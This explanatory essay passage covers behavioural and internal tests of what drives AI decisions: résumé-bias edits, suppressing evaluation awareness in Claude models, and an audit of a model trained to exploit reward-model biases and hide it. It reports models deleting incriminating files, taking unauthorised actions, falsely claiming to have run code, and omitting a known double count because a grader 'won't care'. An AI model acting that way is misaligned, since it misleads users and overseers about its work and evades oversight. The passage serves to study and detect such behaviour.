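Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no behavioural or internal measure can be an objective measure of goal-directedness. One of their arguments is that the same goal-directed behaviour can be described in more or less specific terms. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal may be that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. We could add to this list without limit, and we cannot choose between the descriptions by watching the mouse reach the cheese.

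They also argue that a goal may depend partly on the environment. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and has no internal state that stands for cheese as such. A test of its internal states would find only "yellow", but they think we can still say that the mouse is searching for cheese.

They object to internal tests because different networks, or even different parts of one network, can pursue the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about the tests discussed above, because the classifier used only the weights and nobody intervened on the networks while they were running.

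The argument about descriptions is stronger, but it does not show that every question about goals lacks an objective answer. We can ask whether the mouse would go to white cheese or to a yellow toy, just as experimenters made agents choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Someone has to choose the alternatives, and a different choice may produce a different description of the goal. But once the alternatives are fixed, what the mouse does is a matter of fact. The claim that the mouse's goal is cheese is too vague to test until someone specifies the alternatives, as in "the mouse prefers a yellow toy to white cheese", which an experiment can refute.

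Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend studying how agents behave in realistic simulations, where several agents can influence each other. Such simulations would produce more varied behaviour, but researchers would still have to decide which features to change.

### Combining behavioural and internal results

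Suppose an experimenter moves a possible target, such as the cheese, and separately edits the internal state that seems to stand for its position. Either change may or may not redirect the agent, so there are four possible combinations. When the maze network pursues the cheese, it belongs in the first row of the table below. The single-layer edits to GPT-OSS-20B belong in the second. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin belongs in one of the last two rows, and only editing its internal state could show which. If an agent moves away from the target, "pursues" in the table should be read as "avoids".

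| Moving the target | Editing its internal stand-in | What this supports | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to the new place | Agent goes to the place that the edit indicates | The agent pursues the target in the tested situations, and the edited state probably carries some of the influence | Whether the target is a means or an end, whether another description fits better, and what the agent does in other situations |
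| Agent goes to the new place | No change | The agent pursues the target in the tested situations | Which internal states matter, and whether the edit missed other copies |
| No change | Agent goes to the place that the edit indicates | Someone can steer the agent with this edit | Whether the agent noticed that the target had moved, whether the edit used a dormant pathway, and whether the agent pursues the target in other situations |
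| No change | No change | The agent probably does not pursue the target in the tested situations | Whether it pursues the target in other situations, and whether both tests failed to change what the agent responds to |

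## What have such tests found in language models that make consequential decisions?

Employers use language models to screen job applicants, and AI companies decide whether to release a model based partly on how it behaves in safety tests. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied three features that could affect such decisions: an applicant's race and gender, whether the model is being tested, and whether an answer would get a high score from the system that grades it during training.

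### Names on résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from the IT sector and asked whether to interview each applicant. They changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest that the applicant was Black or white and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

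These instructions worked with the short prompts that earlier researchers had used. In four open-weight models, the interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all models, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

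GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes or no. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but it came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. (For that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.)

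An employer who tested only the short prompts could have wrongly concluded that the models did not use race, as the robot seemed not to use the lamp until there was no fruit. The gaps are also averages, so they may understate how many decisions changed, as the average did for the bank's loans.

### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also edited the internal states of the open-weight models. They took a separate set of short, artificial scenarios and averaged the model's states for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u for race and another for gender. They then replaced each state v with

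v − (u·v − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. If the averages for Black and white applicants were 6 and 2, for example, b would be 4, and the edit would move every state to 4 along that direction. The two versions of a résumé would then no longer differ there.

They applied this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every token. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In early trials, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers when the component was set to 0 instead of the midpoint.

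The two tests gave consistent results in these models. Changing the name changed the decision, and keeping the name from affecting these directions removed most of that change. Editing every layer reduced the chance of missing a copy of the feature.

The main results lack a useful control, an equally large edit along random directions. Without it, one could suspect that any disturbance of this size makes a model less sensitive to names. The small loss in test scores counts against this, as does the change of at most 1.8 points in average interview rates in the unbiased settings. Some internal edits work less well. Karvonen and Marks report that when Nguyen and Tan used DAS to remove race from two smaller models, the edit roughly halved the bias but did not carry over well to differently worded prompts.

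### What does changing a name change?

A name can suggest age or social class as well as race, so Karvonen and Marks also tested another signal of race. They removed the names and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to suggest Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory to suggest white ones. The models again favoured the applicants who seemed to be Black.

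Colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so this edit doesn't isolate race any better than the first. Karvonen and Marks regard the internal test as their best evidence that race was responsible, because editing the directions they had found using names also removed most of the gap between colleges.

A deeper objection is that nobody can change race or sex while holding everything else fixed. Judea Pearl supported his causal account of discrimination with a US court ruling. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and all else had been equal. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenged this test as a way of detecting discrimination.

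In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) develop the objection for sex. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, much as moving diagonally is part of being a bishop in chess and not an effect of it. They add that the social meanings of sex make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, so a test that removes those meanings would leave out what makes it distinctive. If the same is true of race, a historically Black college on a résumé is more than a clue to a separate trait that an experimenter could switch.

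One reply is to measure the effects of race along different routes and decide which routes are fair. For instance, an employer might accept an effect through years of experience but not one through the applicant's name. A second essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that this approach still begins by switching race at the top of a causal diagram. The approach therefore seems to need the separation that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny.

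A better reply for language models is to report only an effect of the name, as the bank should. This makes the causal finding defensible, but not every conclusion people might draw from it. A model could pass the name test and still mark down graduates of Howard University, and the employer would have to decide whether that was racial discrimination.

The shared internal direction does not settle the dispute either. It could represent race as a single trait, or a bundle of the kind of social associations that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think make up a social status. In either case, names and colleges could affect decisions through the same internal states.

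### Suppressing the signs of a test

A model may refuse to destroy evidence because it would refuse in any situation, or because the situation looks like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out the second explanation for some of the model's low deception rates.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers investigated this by editing the model's internal states. They picked 14 directions that seemed related to tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the model's states on two contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The researchers pushed the model's states away from one direction at a time, at every token, and counted misaligned actions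 such as deleting incriminating files.

| Scenarios | Answers that mention a test, without the edit | Misaligned actions, without the edit | Misaligned actions, with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first set of 100 prompts, most directions produced misbehaviour rates of 1% to 5% or had no effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4, unedited, misbehaved in about 11% of those scenarios and in over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of the newer model's good behaviour but not all of it.

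As a control, the researchers pushed the model away from ten randomly chosen features, at the same strength they had used for the ten test-related features, and saw no misaligned actions. But they did not match the strength of the four directions from contrasting prompts, so the control does not cover those. The most striking example in the card, in which the model deleted files it had previously refused to delete, used one of these four directions. Anthropic accepts that this edit may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

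A direction could also combine recognition of tests with something closer to ethics, so that suppressing it would change both. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the text that activates the features refers to good or bad conduct, but it cannot rule it out. The risk is similar to that of an edit to a robot that changes the fruit's unit and the lamp's unit together.

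These experiments changed only the model's internal state. The matching input test would present the same scenario twice, once with signs that it was artificial and once without. Comparing the three rows of the table can't replace that test, because the scenarios differ in many other ways. Without that test, it is hard to know whether a rate of 8–9% is higher or lower than the rate in real use, especially since an edit can act through a dormant pathway.

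### Later models and other laboratories

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. In February 2026, it reported that suppressing a model's recognition of tests modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports a similar pattern for Claude Mythos Preview.

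Anthropic raises a possible innocent explanation for this pattern in Opus 4.6. Considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, a suspicious request from a real user would prompt the same caution, and suppressing that caution would make the model look worse than it is in ordinary use.

Researchers suppressed a related feature in Claude Mythos 5, the presence of someone or something grading the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. According to Digital Applied (2026), it changed the presentation, such as hedging, but not the code itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests much more often than earlier models do, but describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

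*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. The researchers derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". At the best layer of each model, this direction ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one over 70% of the time.

The models rarely mentioned tests in their answers to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. A separate language model judged that at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of a test. The internal reading barely predicted which answers would mention one. The highest correlation in any model was 0.19, and in four of the six models the correlation was no better than with random directions.

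Editing the state had a clearer effect. In three of the four models that Heidari and colleagues edited, pushing the state towards "evaluation" raised the judge's score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth model often returned empty answers. A direction can therefore influence what a model writes about tests even if the direction's ordinary variation does not predict what the model writes about them. But the researchers did not score the answers for honesty, so the study does not show whether the edits changed the models' conduct.

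Some researchers judge such directions only by how well they separate two sets of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) validates its steering vectors this way on a new dataset. This method tests whether the model encodes a difference between the sets, not whether it uses that difference in its decisions. Good separation may not even show that the difference concerns tests, since benchmark questions and real conversations also differ in topic, style and length.

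Researchers can check an edit on models whose behaviour they know in advance. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently during evaluations. Heidari and colleagues report that internal edits in this line of work weakened this behaviour and moved the models' outputs towards those they give in ordinary use.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of a person. Reward models have biases, and a language model may learn to exploit them in ways that make its answers worse for the user. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to discover its objective.

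According to notes by chrisg777, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model first read invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and penalised it for admitting this. It also exploited the other five, although no one had rewarded it for doing so.

Marks and colleagues also described new biases in the prompt, and the model followed them more when the prompt attributed them to reward models. Suppose we tell a model in one prompt that reward models rate answers about birds highly, and in another that newspaper editors do. A model with a fixed list of habits would respond to both prompts in the same way. A model that writes about birds mainly after the first prompt is using information about what reward models rate highly. Since both prompts mention birds, this input test distinguishes the goal of getting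 high ratings from reward models from an interest in birds.

The researchers could design such tests because they already knew the objective. The four teams did not know it and needed a way to guess it, which three of them managed. UNU, the United Nations University, reports that sparse autoencoders helped the teams connect the model's odd behaviour with training documents about the biases of reward models. This was decoding rather than intervention, and it helped by suggesting what to look for in the documents and in the model's behaviour.

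According to OwnYourAI, the team that failed could only send prompts to the model and read its answers. The other teams had access to the model's internal states and could also search its training data, and four teams are too few to tell how much each kind of access helped. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built a more suitable testbed, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours and an automated auditor whose tools researchers can add or remove. Earlier, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open copy of the original kind of model so others could try their methods on it.

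### Stated reasons and actual influences

The hiring study shows that asking a model for its reasons, though much easier than running these experiments, can fail to reveal which features affect its decisions. Karvonen and Marks collected written justifications from three commercial models in settings where the models favoured some groups. They searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender.

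They then tried Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at length before answering. In a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often, they found 63 résumés for which changing the name reversed the decision. Its reasoning contained no mention of race or gender in any of these cases either.

This does not prove that the model was hiding its reasons, because the name may have affected how generously it judged the same work experience without being mentioned in its written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more accurate in tasks that a model cannot do without it, whereas plausible reasons for rejecting a résumé are easy to produce afterwards. Reasoning can also change the decision it is supposed to explain, as when it removed the racial gap for Meta.

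In 2026, Anthropic began to compare models' written reasoning with the output of a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates internal states into short descriptions. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a case in which an early version of the model audited expenses. Two rules applied to one receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. The model wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. The descriptions of its internal states at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and didn't note the overlap.

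Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes a case that is easier to check. An early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and claimed that the second had won "in my runs". The claim was false because the model had no tool for running code. The descriptions of the model's internal states included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

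In the same review, the researchers found cases in which the model's states seemed to represent a test. In some, the model behaved well without mentioning the test, and in others it took an unauthorised action, so recognising a test does not always go with better conduct. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Opus 5, also warns that models may act on such recognition without mentioning it, so good results in the Institute's tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

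The autoencoder's descriptions are readings of internal states, so they have the same limitation as a probe. In the game example, we can confirm from the transcript that no simulation took place, but we have no comparable evidence that a thought about a grader led to the missing note in the expense report. To test that, an experimenter could suppress the state, rerun the audit and check whether the note appears, then repeat the run with an equally large edit along an unrelated direction as a control.
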